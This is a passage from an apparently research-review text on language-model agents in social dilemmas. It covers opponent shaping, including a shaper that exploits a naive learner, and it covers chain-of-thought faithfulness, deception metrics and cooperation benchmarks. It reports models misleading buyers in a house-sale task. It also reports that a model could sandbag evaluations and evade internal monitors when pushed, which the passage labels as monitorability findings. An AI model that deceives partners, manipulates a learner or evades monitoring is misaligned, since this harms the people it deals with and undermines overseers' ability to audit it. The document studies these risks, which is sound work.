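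The method has also worked with only one family of models. When the researchers trained Olmo 3 7B on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs failed. After about 400 steps, the model's choices became far more random and its output malformed. The researchers did not tune the settings for Olmo, so different ones might have helped.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports another reason for caution. Its attempt to reproduce the original prisoner's dilemma result of Duque and colleagues with small networks failed in all six runs. The original code for that experiment isn't public and the original paper doesn't state the payoffs, so Lee, Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the method and guess some details. Their failure could reflect a difference in implementation. Piche and colleagues got the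 method to work in the prisoner's dilemma and have released their code, but three of them also worked on the original algorithm, so their success is not independent confirmation.

All of the language-model experiments had two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for larger groups, with a separate term for each partner, but doesn't apply it to language models. Punishment is harder to target in larger groups, because an agent that responds to one greedy member by claiming more for itself may also hurt the members that cooperated.

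The tests don't provide a worst-case guarantee either. Such a guarantee is easy to work out for exact tit-for-tat in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, where no partner can push its average payoff below 0.9. But a trained language model only approximates the strategy, and its partner can send any message. Piche and colleagues add that a worst case is hard to define in general-sum games. For example, a partner might do the most damage by sacrificing its own payoff, which a selfish partner would not do.

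Lee and colleagues tested a more systematic way to look for weaknesses. They repeatedly trained exploiters against their agent, added those exploiters to its training partners and retrained it. In Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game, this reduced the agent's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144. In the prisoner's dilemma, it made no clear difference to the agent's tournament score.

### Shaping a partner for profit

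Opponent shaping does not guarantee a fair result. Garcia Segura and colleagues showed this with ShapeLLM, a method for training one language model to influence how another learns. Both players used the small model Gemma-2-2b-it.

ShapeLLM treats the partner's learning as part of a longer game. One model, the shaper, plays five episodes of 20 rounds against a naive learner, which updates its weights after each episode. The shaper updates only after all five, using its total payoff. It can therefore learn to give up points early and score more later, once the partner has learned to cooperate. The shaper's prompt contains the last pair of moves and a count of every earlier outcome, so it can track how the partner changes without seeing the partner's weights.

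| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In Chicken, each player gains by going straight if the other swerves, but both do badly if neither swerves.

The prisoner's dilemma result is the most extreme, because the naive learner ends up with much less than the 1 point it could get in any round by defecting. The shaper cooperates often at first, then less, but still enough to keep the learner cooperating. Finally, it gradually stops cooperating almost entirely. By then, training has led the learner to a strategy that serves the shaper's interests instead of its own.

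The learner's starting strategy made little difference. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and all ended with less than 0.1 points per round.

The same method can help both players if their interests are closer. In Stag Hunt, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but hunting a hare is safer when the other player might not join in. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hares, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, both players hunted stags and earned 3.96 each.

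Garcia Segura and colleagues also made the prisoner's dilemma cooperative by raising the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation above all its others. The learner, whose payoffs stayed the same, earned 2.86 points instead of 1. When they instead rewarded the shaper for the sum of both payoffs, the equilibrium shifted to one in which the shaper cooperates and its partner defects, because the sum alone gives the shaper no reason to insist on mutual cooperation.

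These experiments used one small model, simple two-action games, and single-token moves. Conversation could make shaping more effective, for instance through promises, or it could make shaping easier for the partner to detect. Most models don't update their weights after every few games with a particular partner, so the risk is greatest for agents that keep learning from their interactions.

Lee and colleagues found that exploitation and cooperation can come from the same learning rule. They trained a small network, DUOS, to decide how an agent changes its strategy after each match of the prisoner's dilemma. After 50 matches against naive learners, the DUOS agent was cooperating in only 16.4% of rounds, while the naive learners were cooperating in 92.9%. When it played copies of itself, both agents cooperated in 93.4% of rounds on average.

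To test whether the changes in strategy mattered, Lee and colleagues repeated the matches with the DUOS agent's final strategy fixed from the start. The naive learners then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the agent's changing behavior had evidently taught them to cooperate. Shaping may explain only part of the agent's cooperation with copies of itself. A simpler possible explanation is that the training program gave both agents the average of their payoffs during self-play, which is equivalent to a summed reward.

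An agent's success in self-play therefore doesn't show how it will treat a less sophisticated partner. Piche and colleagues' tests with unconditional cooperators provide some evidence of this, although those cooperators did not learn during the games.

### Foresight without a social dilemma

*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) adapts LOLA's idea to language models more directly. It adds a correction to PPO that estimates how the agent's current update will affect the partner's next one, and how that change will affect the agent's own payoff. It uses an approximation to avoid calculating second derivatives, which would take a lot of compute.

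Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B were trained on two word games. In Cooperative RSA, a speaker mentions one feature of an object at a time, and both players get a higher reward if the listener identifies the object quickly. In Competitive Taboo, an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word, and the defender tries to guess the word first.

The researchers then tested the models on seven strategic games from the γ-Bench collection. After training on both word games, Llama averaged 60.1 with the foresight term and 56.7 with ordinary PPO, while Qwen averaged 64.3 and 62.1. Wang and colleagues report an average of 51.5 for Qwen before training, but its scores on the seven games average 57.7, so Qwen's total gain is about half as large as it appears in their table.

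The results suggest that anticipating a partner's learning improves strategic skill. They provide little evidence about conditional cooperation, because neither training game is a social dilemma. The players have identical interests in one and opposite interests in the other, so a model can't learn from either game when to trust a partner who could gain by betraying it. The γ-Bench scores also don't measure how well a model resists exploitation.

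### Cooperation learned from varied partners

Advantage Alignment needs the partner's payoffs during training and a carefully chosen β. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce cooperation without either if the training partners vary enough.

The agents were small sequence models trained on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. They chose each move based on the whole game so far. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy chosen at random. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the moves what kind of partner they had.

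On average over ten runs, the agents learned to cooperate with each other under both learning algorithms. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies or identified the partner at the start of each game, the agents ended up defecting.

Weis and colleagues tested their explanation in stages. First, they trained an agent only against the fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and switch to a best response. They then froze this adaptable agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means it made cooperating the better choice for its partner while keeping most of the benefit for itself. Finally, they trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each pressured the other into cooperating more, and the pair moved towards mutual cooperation.

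This also explains why identifying the partner prevented cooperation. An agent that knows its partner from the start doesn't need to adapt during the game, so there is no adaptation for its partner to influence.

Piche and colleagues' buffer of past agents did not have this effect by itself. The past agents may have been too similar to one another, whereas random strategies include some that reward cooperation and punish defection. Nobody has tested this explanation by training language models with a similarly varied set of partners.

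Training with varied partners might not teach agents restraint, however. The best response to a fixed strategy that always cooperates is to always defect, so this training also rewards agents for exploiting anyone who doesn't retaliate. Weis and colleagues expect their approach to suit large language models, which already adapt to what happens in a conversation. But their agents were small networks that could only cooperate or defect, so the experiments didn't test how agents respond to claims that might be false.

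## Transparency of the model's reasoning and messages

Agents that talk can profit from lies, as when a small trained model convinced GPT-OSS-120B that scissors beat rock. Developers often present transparency as a protection, and Zhu and colleagues list it among the benefits of GTAlign. But the word covers three separate properties:

- **Readable reasoning:** a person can follow what the model writes before it answers.
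- **Faithful reasoning:** the written reasoning states what in fact determined the answer.
- **Honest messages:** what the model tells its partner gives a true picture, as far as the model knows the truth.

A model can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose a model is selling a used car that was once in a crash, and its instructions happen to include the figure $9,000.

| Property | Written reasoning | What determines the price | Message to the buyer |
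|---|---|---|---|
| Readable only | "Similar cars sell for $9,000, so I'll ask for that." | The figure in the instructions, whatever similar cars sell for | "It has never been in a crash." |
| Faithful only | A calculation in a code that nobody else can read | That calculation | "It has never been in a crash." |
| Honest only | A string of random characters | The figure in the instructions | "It was in a crash two years ago." |

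Readable reasoning can mislead an auditor if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision. Even reasoning that is both readable and faithful doesn't protect a buyer who sees only the messages. Honest messages don't guarantee a good outcome either. In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents told the truth about their hands and then claimed every coin.

### What the matrix-reasoning scores measure

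GTAlign's output is easy to read because the trained model writes its four blocks correctly nearly every time and the payoff matrix has only six cells. The reply leaves out the matrix because the training prompt forbids mentioning payoffs or the analysis there, so users see the matrix only if the provider chooses to show it.

Zhu and colleagues tested the model's reasoning by having a program work out the correct actions from each matrix the model had written. An LLM judge then checked whether the model's analysis named one of those actions.

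| Model | Mathematics | Writing | Ambiguous questions | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.527 | 0.442 | 0.291 | 0.510 | 0.44 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.762 | 0.754 | 0.513 | 0.825 | 0.71 |
| User-only reward | 0.687 | 0.742 | 0.603 | 0.756 | 0.70 |
| Model-only reward | 0.913 | 0.909 | **0.910** | 0.885 | 0.90 |
| Average of the two | **0.934** | 0.912 | 0.851 | 0.927 | 0.91 |
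| GTAlign | 0.914 | **0.964** | 0.897 | **0.935** | **0.93** |

Only the three models whose reward included L, which gives points for solving the matrix, scored high. Rewarding that skill evidently teaches it, and the geometric mean adds little.

The marking is lenient. An analysis gets full marks if it clearly names at least one correct action, even if it also names wrong ones, and half marks for a vague hint. An action also counts as correct under the judge's instructions if it belongs to any Pareto-efficient cell, and such a cell can be terrible for one side. For example, a cell with 5 for the user and −5 for the model qualifies as long as no other cell gives the user 5 or more.

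A full score is even compatible with choosing the wrong reply. The training prompt contains this sample matrix, shown here with the user's payoff first:

| | Direct answer | Answer plus question | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear question** | 4.3, 4.2 | 1.9, 2.2 | 3.5, 3.1 |
| **Vague question** | 1.8, 2.0 | 2.1, 2.0 | 1.2, 1.3 |

A direct answer to a clear question is best for both parties, so it is the only Pareto-efficient cell. If the user's question is vague, the best reply is an answer plus a question, which totals 4.1, compared with 3.8 for a direct answer. But the prompt's instruction is to pick the best of all six cells, so a model that follows it will answer a vague question directly, and the judge will give it full marks.

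The judge receives only the analysis and the list of correct actions. Without the user's question or the final response, it can't check whether the payoffs are realistic or whether the response carries out the chosen action. If the model wrote that a user in a hurry would welcome a long series of questions, and then chose to ask them, it could still get a perfect score.

The payoffs the model writes may not reflect what users want. The reward that discouraged equal payoffs in every cell encourages the model to vary the numbers, but gives it no new information about users' preferences.

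### Editing the matrix to change the reply

Testing faithfulness requires changing the matrix to see whether the reply changes too. Zhu and colleagues did this to adapt the model to its provider's pricing. Under a subscription, users pay a fixed fee and don't mind how many tokens a reply uses, while the provider saves money on short replies. Under per-token pricing, users want fewer tokens, but the provider earns more from longer replies.

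A program can switch a model between subscription and per-token pricing without retraining it. If the model was trained for subscriptions, the program stops it after the payoff matrix, subtracts a token cost from the user's payoffs, and lets it continue with the analysis and the response. If the model was trained for per-token pricing, the program instead subtracts the token cost from the model's payoffs, which then represent the provider's expenses.

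The table uses invented numbers for a vague question. Each pair gives the user's payoff first.

| Reply | Original payoffs | Token cost to user | Edited payoffs | Original total | Edited total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 3.5, 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0, 3.0 | **6.5** | 5.0 |
| Direct answer | 3.0, 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.7, 2.8 | 5.8 | **5.5** |
| Answer plus question | 2.8, 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.0, 2.5 | 5.3 | 4.5 |

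When the user pays per token, the clarifying question's payoff falls the most because it leads to a longer conversation, and the direct answer becomes the best choice. In the published example, the model also switches to a direct answer.

This is evidence that the matrix affects the reply, because the user's question, the rationale and the model's weights all stay the same. But Zhu and colleagues only illustrate the effect with real outputs from the model. They don't report how many matrices they edited or how often the reply changed as intended. They also give no comparison with unedited matrices. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the reply may sometimes change even when the matrix doesn't.

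Even if the reply always followed the edits, the original matrix could still be a rationalization. The model might already be likely to give a certain reply when it starts writing, and then fill in payoffs that support it. Editing those payoffs would change the reply, even though they were not the reason for the first one. The user-only model makes this more plausible because it handled most ambiguous questions well but rarely wrote the four blocks correctly, which shows that a model of this size can choose a suitable reply without the full procedure.

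### Edits that favor the provider

Zhu and colleagues warn that a provider could edit the payoffs at users' expense, but they add that auditors can read an explicit payoff matrix and that the geometric mean approaches zero as the user's welfare does.

The geometric mean protects the user only weakly. Under per-token pricing, the user's payments are the provider's revenue. Suppose the provider adds these payments to the model's payoffs in the invented example. The clarifying question is then worth 2.0 to the user and 4.5 to the model, and the direct answer is worth 2.7 and 3.1. The clarifying question again scores higher by both the sum (6.5 to 5.8) and the geometric mean (3.0 to 2.9), although the user would prefer the direct answer. The geometric mean doesn't prevent this because the user's payoff is nowhere near zero.

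This edit could be made with honest numbers. Zhu and colleagues say that providers benefit from higher token use under per-token pricing, but their program subtracts the cost from the user's payoffs without adding the revenue to the model's. If it did both, the payments would cancel out of the sum, and the replies would rank the same by that sum as before any edit.

Auditing is a stronger safeguard, but an auditor would need the matrix the model wrote, the matrix the provider substituted, and evidence that replies follow the matrix. A user who sees only the reply therefore cannot do the audit.

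### Tests of faithful reasoning

Other researchers have developed stricter tests of whether written reasoning determines a model's answers. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes two definitions of faithfulness. The consistency-based definition requires the model's written step and its solution to both be correct. The intervention-based definition also requires the solution to follow the written step when researchers change that step.

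Suppose a model simplifies (2 + 3) × 4 to 5 × 4 and answers 20. Researchers then change the middle step to 6 × 4. A model that relies on its written steps will answer 24, while one that works directly from the question will still answer 20. Both models' steps were consistent with their answers before the change, so researchers can distinguish the two only by intervening. GTAlign's matrix-reasoning score is closer to a consistency check, while the pricing edit is an intervention.

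*RFEval* (2026) combines the two ideas by requiring that the reasoning and the answer support the same position, and that altering the reasoning affect what the model writes next. A GTAlign output would fail the first requirement if its analysis chose to ask a clarifying question but its response answered directly.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) designs each change so that a particular new answer should follow, then checks whether the model gives that answer. This is more informative than a drop in accuracy, which could mean only that the change confused the model. For GTAlign, researchers could edit the matrices for a few hundred questions so that a chosen action becomes the best one, then count how often the model switches to it. They could also make edits that don't change the best action, which shouldn't change the reply either.

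Tests of other models give reasons for caution about trusting a model's written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on naturally worded questions. Models had systematic biases that their written justifications did not mention, and they sometimes solved problems with clearly illogical shortcuts. Reasoning models were generally more faithful but had the same weaknesses.

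Another common test is to put a hint about the answer in the prompt and see whether the model admits to using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. Disclosure also depends on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

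A model that reports one kind of influence may leave out another. For example, GTAlign's matrix could accurately reflect the cost of tokens without revealing the model's habit of asking questions. But training rewards GTAlign for solving its matrix, which might make it follow its written reasoning more closely than a model that reasons freely.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Monitorability is how well someone can detect a model's misbehavior by reading its reasoning. It differs from faithfulness because, as *Lie to Me* explains, a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits important factors.

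OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tasks. The model card, which describes Astra's tests, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to the technology news site The Stack.

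These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. The company found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and in its other evaluations Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still concludes that developers need auditing methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

Changes in model design could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation without producing text. The safety experts who raised concerns feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read the models' reasoning at all, though they were not necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning.

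GTAlign's small model is far less capable than Astra. But the argument that auditors can rely on its matrix depends on written reasoning remaining a good guide to behavior, which may become less likely as models improve.

### Measuring deception by the listener's beliefs

Researchers can study honesty without access to a model's reasoning. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures how a speaker's messages change what a listener believes.

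Their experiments pair a speaker with a listener that has no instructions to suspect deception. Both are language models. In three of the tasks, the speaker is a seller inviting a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, or a charity worker asking for a donation. The fourth task is Deal or No Deal, the negotiation game that Liao and colleagues used for self-play. A language model estimates the listener's beliefs, and the researchers compare them with the truth:

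$$R = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big)$$

Here φ is the list of facts, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The listener's beliefs are b₀ before the speaker's first message and bₙ after the n-th and last one. The double bars mean the sum of the differences between belief and truth over all the facts. The result, called belief misalignment, is positive if the listener ends up further from the truth.

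In the house task, the house is small, has a garage and a basement but no backyard, and is in a noisy neighborhood. Suppose the buyer starts out 50% confident of each of the five possible features, so the buyer's beliefs differ from the truth by a total of 2.5. In four messages, the seller makes the buyer 90% confident that the house is big, has a garage and is in a quiet area. The total difference rises by 0.4 to 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.9, so belief misalignment is 0.4/4 = 0.1 per message.

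The measure can detect deception that involves no false statement. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer asks if the area is quiet, and the seller praises a nearby bakery instead. If the buyer takes this as a yes, misalignment rises. But true statements can offset lies. If the seller in the calculation above had also made the buyer 90% confident about the basement, the total difference would have been 2.5 again, and the score would have been zero despite two lies.

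The measure does not depend on the speaker's intentions, so a confused model can get the same score as a deliberate liar. Philosophers disagree about whether deception must be intentional, but the listener's beliefs are equally wrong whether the model was confused or lying.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared belief misalignment with four other measures. Twenty people rated the deceptiveness of 60 conversations.

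| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | How far beliefs move away from the truth | **0.788** |
| Deceptive regret | How far beliefs move in any direction | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Share of messages that a judge calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages with false information | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | A judge's average rating from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

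Both belief-based measures did better than the three based on individual messages. With only 60 conversations, the gap between the top two could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then tested eight models without telling them to deceive. They report deception in 26% of turns by default, and 43% for models that developers had trained with human feedback. These figures are hard to interpret because they may come from different measures. The 26% matches the average deception count over the four tasks, while the 43% matches the average belief misalignment. If so, comparing them does not show that training with human feedback makes models more deceptive.

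The formula gives a negative number when a listener's beliefs become more accurate, but the published scores run from 0 to 1. If the researchers rescaled the formula's output in the simplest way, 0.5 means no change, and the average of 0.41 indicates a slight improvement in accuracy.

Comparisons within a task are clearer. The table shows belief misalignment for two Llama models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions.

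| Task | 8 billion parameters, before → after | 70 billion parameters, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| House showing | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.20 → 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 → 0.13 | 0.52 → 0.33 |

This training made both models more misleading as sellers and less misleading as nutritionists. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the training increases deception when deception helps with the task. A seller can benefit from a buyer's false beliefs, but a patient's false beliefs are less useful to a nutritionist who wants the patient to get better.

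### Training a model to mislead less

Abdulhai and colleagues also penalized belief misalignment in training. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 9,700 dialogue pairs from the house task and tested it on another 2,400. Because the penalty covers the whole conversation, it can discourage a series of small distortions that checking each message separately might miss.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
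|---|---|---|
| Llama, before instruction training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama, after instruction training | **0.53** | 0.49 |
| Imitation of conversations | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| REINFORCE with the deception penalty | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO with the deception penalty | 0.40 | **0.11** |

PPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced misalignment by 77.6% compared with the instruction-trained model. The task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, although Abdulhai and colleagues say PPO did not significantly sacrifice task performance. Imitating filtered conversations cut misalignment by about half with almost no loss of task reward. Scores varied widely between conversations, with standard deviations of about 0.2 for most methods.

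A lower task reward isn't necessarily a flaw. The house never fully matches what the buyer wants, so an honest seller should fail to persuade some buyers who would have come if misled. The comparison doesn't include the buyers' payoffs, so it doesn't show whether they gained as much as the seller lost.

Instructing the models to be truthful did not reliably reduce misalignment. In the house task, Gemma's misalignment fell from 0.48 to 0.33 with this instruction, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's rose from 0.67 to 0.75.

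The training result may not carry over to other facts. The house appears to have the same five features in every conversation, so the model could have learned to recite them rather than to report whatever is true. Testing it on a house with different features would show which it learned. The reward also depends on a language model's estimate of the listener's beliefs, so the model can learn to exploit errors in that estimate, just as a model trained with GTAlign can learn to exploit its judge's errors.

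Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss some ways of misleading people, such as manipulative framing and strategic ambiguity. They also treated each fact as independent, although people often infer one fact from another. For example, a buyer who is truthfully told that a house has many bathrooms may wrongly assume that it has many bedrooms.

Own-payoff training could include a penalty of this kind whenever the program has access to the truth. In GameTalk's pricing game, for instance, the program could compare the price the partner expected with the price the trained model charged. The model would still gain by undercutting its partner, but it would lose points for first persuading the partner to expect a higher price.

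## Benchmarks of cooperation and transfer beyond the training game

Most of the trained agents described so far have played only the games they were trained on, and only with partners built by the same researchers. Benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone can run on any model, allow broader comparisons. But their designers define cooperation differently, so the same agent can do well on one benchmark and badly on another.

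### What counts as cooperation

Some researchers count cooperative moves, and others add up the players' payoffs. When agents share a resource, such as a fishing ground, researchers can check whether it survives. In games where all players have the same goal, they record how well the team does.

Suppose three groups each fish their own lake for ten months. Each lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after a month's fishing doubles, up to that limit. So a group can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely.

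| Group | Monthly catch | Months with a sustainable catch | Total catch | Fish left at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 10 tonnes | **100%** | 100 tonnes | **Yes** |
| Steady | 50 tonnes | **100%** | 500 tonnes | **Yes** |
| Last-minute | 50 tonnes, then 100 in the last month | 90% | **550 tonnes** | No |

The last-minute group has the highest total, although it leaves the lake empty. It ranks last on the other two measures, but those don't distinguish the steady group from the timid one, which catches only a fifth as much.

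One player's score can also be a poor guide to the other's. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) paired models with the recorded choices of university students in a bargaining game. Without communicating, the two players assign each disk on a board to one of them. If they agree, that player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, each loses a fifth of it. GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B both averaged about 28.5 points, but the students' choices averaged 18.8 points with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one, so the larger model was a much better partner.

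Welfare Diplomacy (2023), an early benchmark by Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, changed the board game Diplomacy so that players could score by looking after their own populations as well as by conquest. It measured the players' total welfare and how easily an opponent could exploit an agent. Models of the time achieved high welfare together but were easy to exploit.

### Short-sighted reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma

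*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. Three were reasoning models, and two were instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The models played against fixed programs, some of them generous and others extortionate, keeping most of the benefit of cooperation for themselves.

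The table shows two measures of conditional cooperation. The first is how much more often a model cooperated with generous programs than with extortionate ones. The second is how much less often it cooperated after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. A perfect score on either is 1.

| Model | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 0.53 | **0.93** |
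| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B (instruction-tuned) | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B with a reminder about later rounds | **0.80** | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the same reminder | −0.10 | −0.18 |

Qwen and DeepSeek adjusted to their partners much more than the instruction-tuned models did. Llama even cooperated more often after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation.

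However, Qwen often defected because its reasoning covered only the current round. In one published example, it assumed that its partner would cooperate with probability p, calculated an expected payoff of 3p for cooperating and 4p + 1 for defecting, and defected because 4p + 1 is always larger. The same short-sighted calculation leads naive training to defection.

Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best move in one round may not bring the highest total. Qwen became better at distinguishing its partners, mainly because it kept cooperating with the generous ones. Llama barely changed. The paper's summary table compares the average of all three reasoning models before the reminder (0.29) with Qwen alone after it (0.80), which makes the gain look almost twice as large as it was.

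Models score better on these measures when they refuse to cooperate with an extortionate partner, but refusing lowers their own payoff. Over 30 rounds against the harsher extortionate program, a model that always cooperates averages about 1.8 points a round and the program about 3.8. If the model always defects, both get 1 point a round. Defecting would raise the model's payoff only if it taught the partner to behave better, and these programs can't learn. A model could therefore do well on this benchmark but get fewer points in the game than it would with Llama's apparent weakness.

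Jung and colleagues formed groups of five copies of the same model and told two copies in each group to keep cooperating. Compared with groups where no copy had this instruction, the other three cooperated about 9 percentage points more often if they were reasoning models and about 10 points less often if they were instruction-tuned models.

### A tournament against 240 strategies

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 known strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It reports that the models did at least as well as the best of these strategies and shared their main traits, such as cooperating first and retaliating after a defection.

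This is weak evidence because the paper doesn't name the models and it counts wins, which are a poor measure of cooperation. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match, because it defects only after its partner has, yet it won both of Axelrod's tournaments on total points.

The comparison with ten human players is also inconsistent. According to the abstract, the models adapted to a change in their partner's strategy about as fast as people or faster, but the introduction describes them as slower. The results table supports the abstract: the models took 3.7 rounds to adapt and people took 5.4. But some of the average payoffs in that table look impossible. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates in 81.4% of rounds can average at most 3.37 points a round, but the table gives 4.25.

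### Contributions to a public good

In a public-goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a common fund that benefits them all. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents played 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to contribute. The program multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. If all seven agents shared one fund, each contributed token returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.23 to the agent that gave it.

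Each round, the agents also chose between two institutions, one of which let members reward and punish each other. They had another 20 tokens for the reward and punishment stage. A reward cost the giver 1 token and gave the receiver 1, while a punishment cost the giver 1 and took 3 from the receiver. Without rewards or punishments, an agent ended a round with 40 tokens if nobody contributed and 52 if everyone contributed everything.

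| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | **18.71** | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | **48.07** |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.57 | 36.95 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 43.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 39.83 |

The first four are ordinary models, and the rest are reasoning models from OpenAI. All the ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models, and o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero. Its written explanation in one round was that contributing zero would maximize its own payoff. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design contributed 18.3 tokens.

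The ranking changes when it is based on payoff. GPT-4o-mini contributed the second most but earned less than three of the reasoning entries. At high effort, o3-mini contributed more than twice as much as o1-mini and still earned less than agents that never contribute.

Punishment explains the difference, because each punishment removes a total of 4 tokens from the group. GPT-4o-mini's contributions should have brought each agent 40 + 0.6 × 14.88 = 48.9 tokens a round, so punishments apparently reduced its payoff by about 7.5 tokens. GPT-4o almost never punished, and its payoff of 48.1 is almost exactly the amount expected from its contributions.

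Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make models less cooperative. *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark, cites similar findings of free-riding by reasoning models in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025). But the models in the table differ in many ways besides reasoning. o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, although the high-effort result comes from a single run.

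### Defection in single-round games

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models defect whether or not they use reasoning. It tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played single rounds of four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a public-goods game, a trust game in which one player can invest in the other, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other.

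The newer models defected consistently in all four games. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated, about half the time in most games and about 20% of the time in the public-goods game.

Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximize its own points, which in a single round of these games means defecting. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their models no goal, and their game lasted 15 rounds. The *CoopEval* result therefore shows that the models can find the selfish move when asked to, but not how they would behave with a different instruction.

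### Changing the rules instead of the model

Tewolde and colleagues propose leaving the models selfish and changing the game so that cooperating raises a model's own payoff. They compared several ways of doing this. The table shows payoffs averaged over the four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Rule | How it works | All six models equally common | After selection |
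|---|---|---|---|
| None | One round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same players continue with an 80% chance of another round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | Players change partners but see each partner's recent moves | 0.32 | – |
| Fuller reputation | Players also see how earlier partners had behaved | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with a published plan choose their moves | 0.70 | **1.00** |
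| Contract | Players agree on binding payments that depend on their moves | **0.80** | **1.00** |

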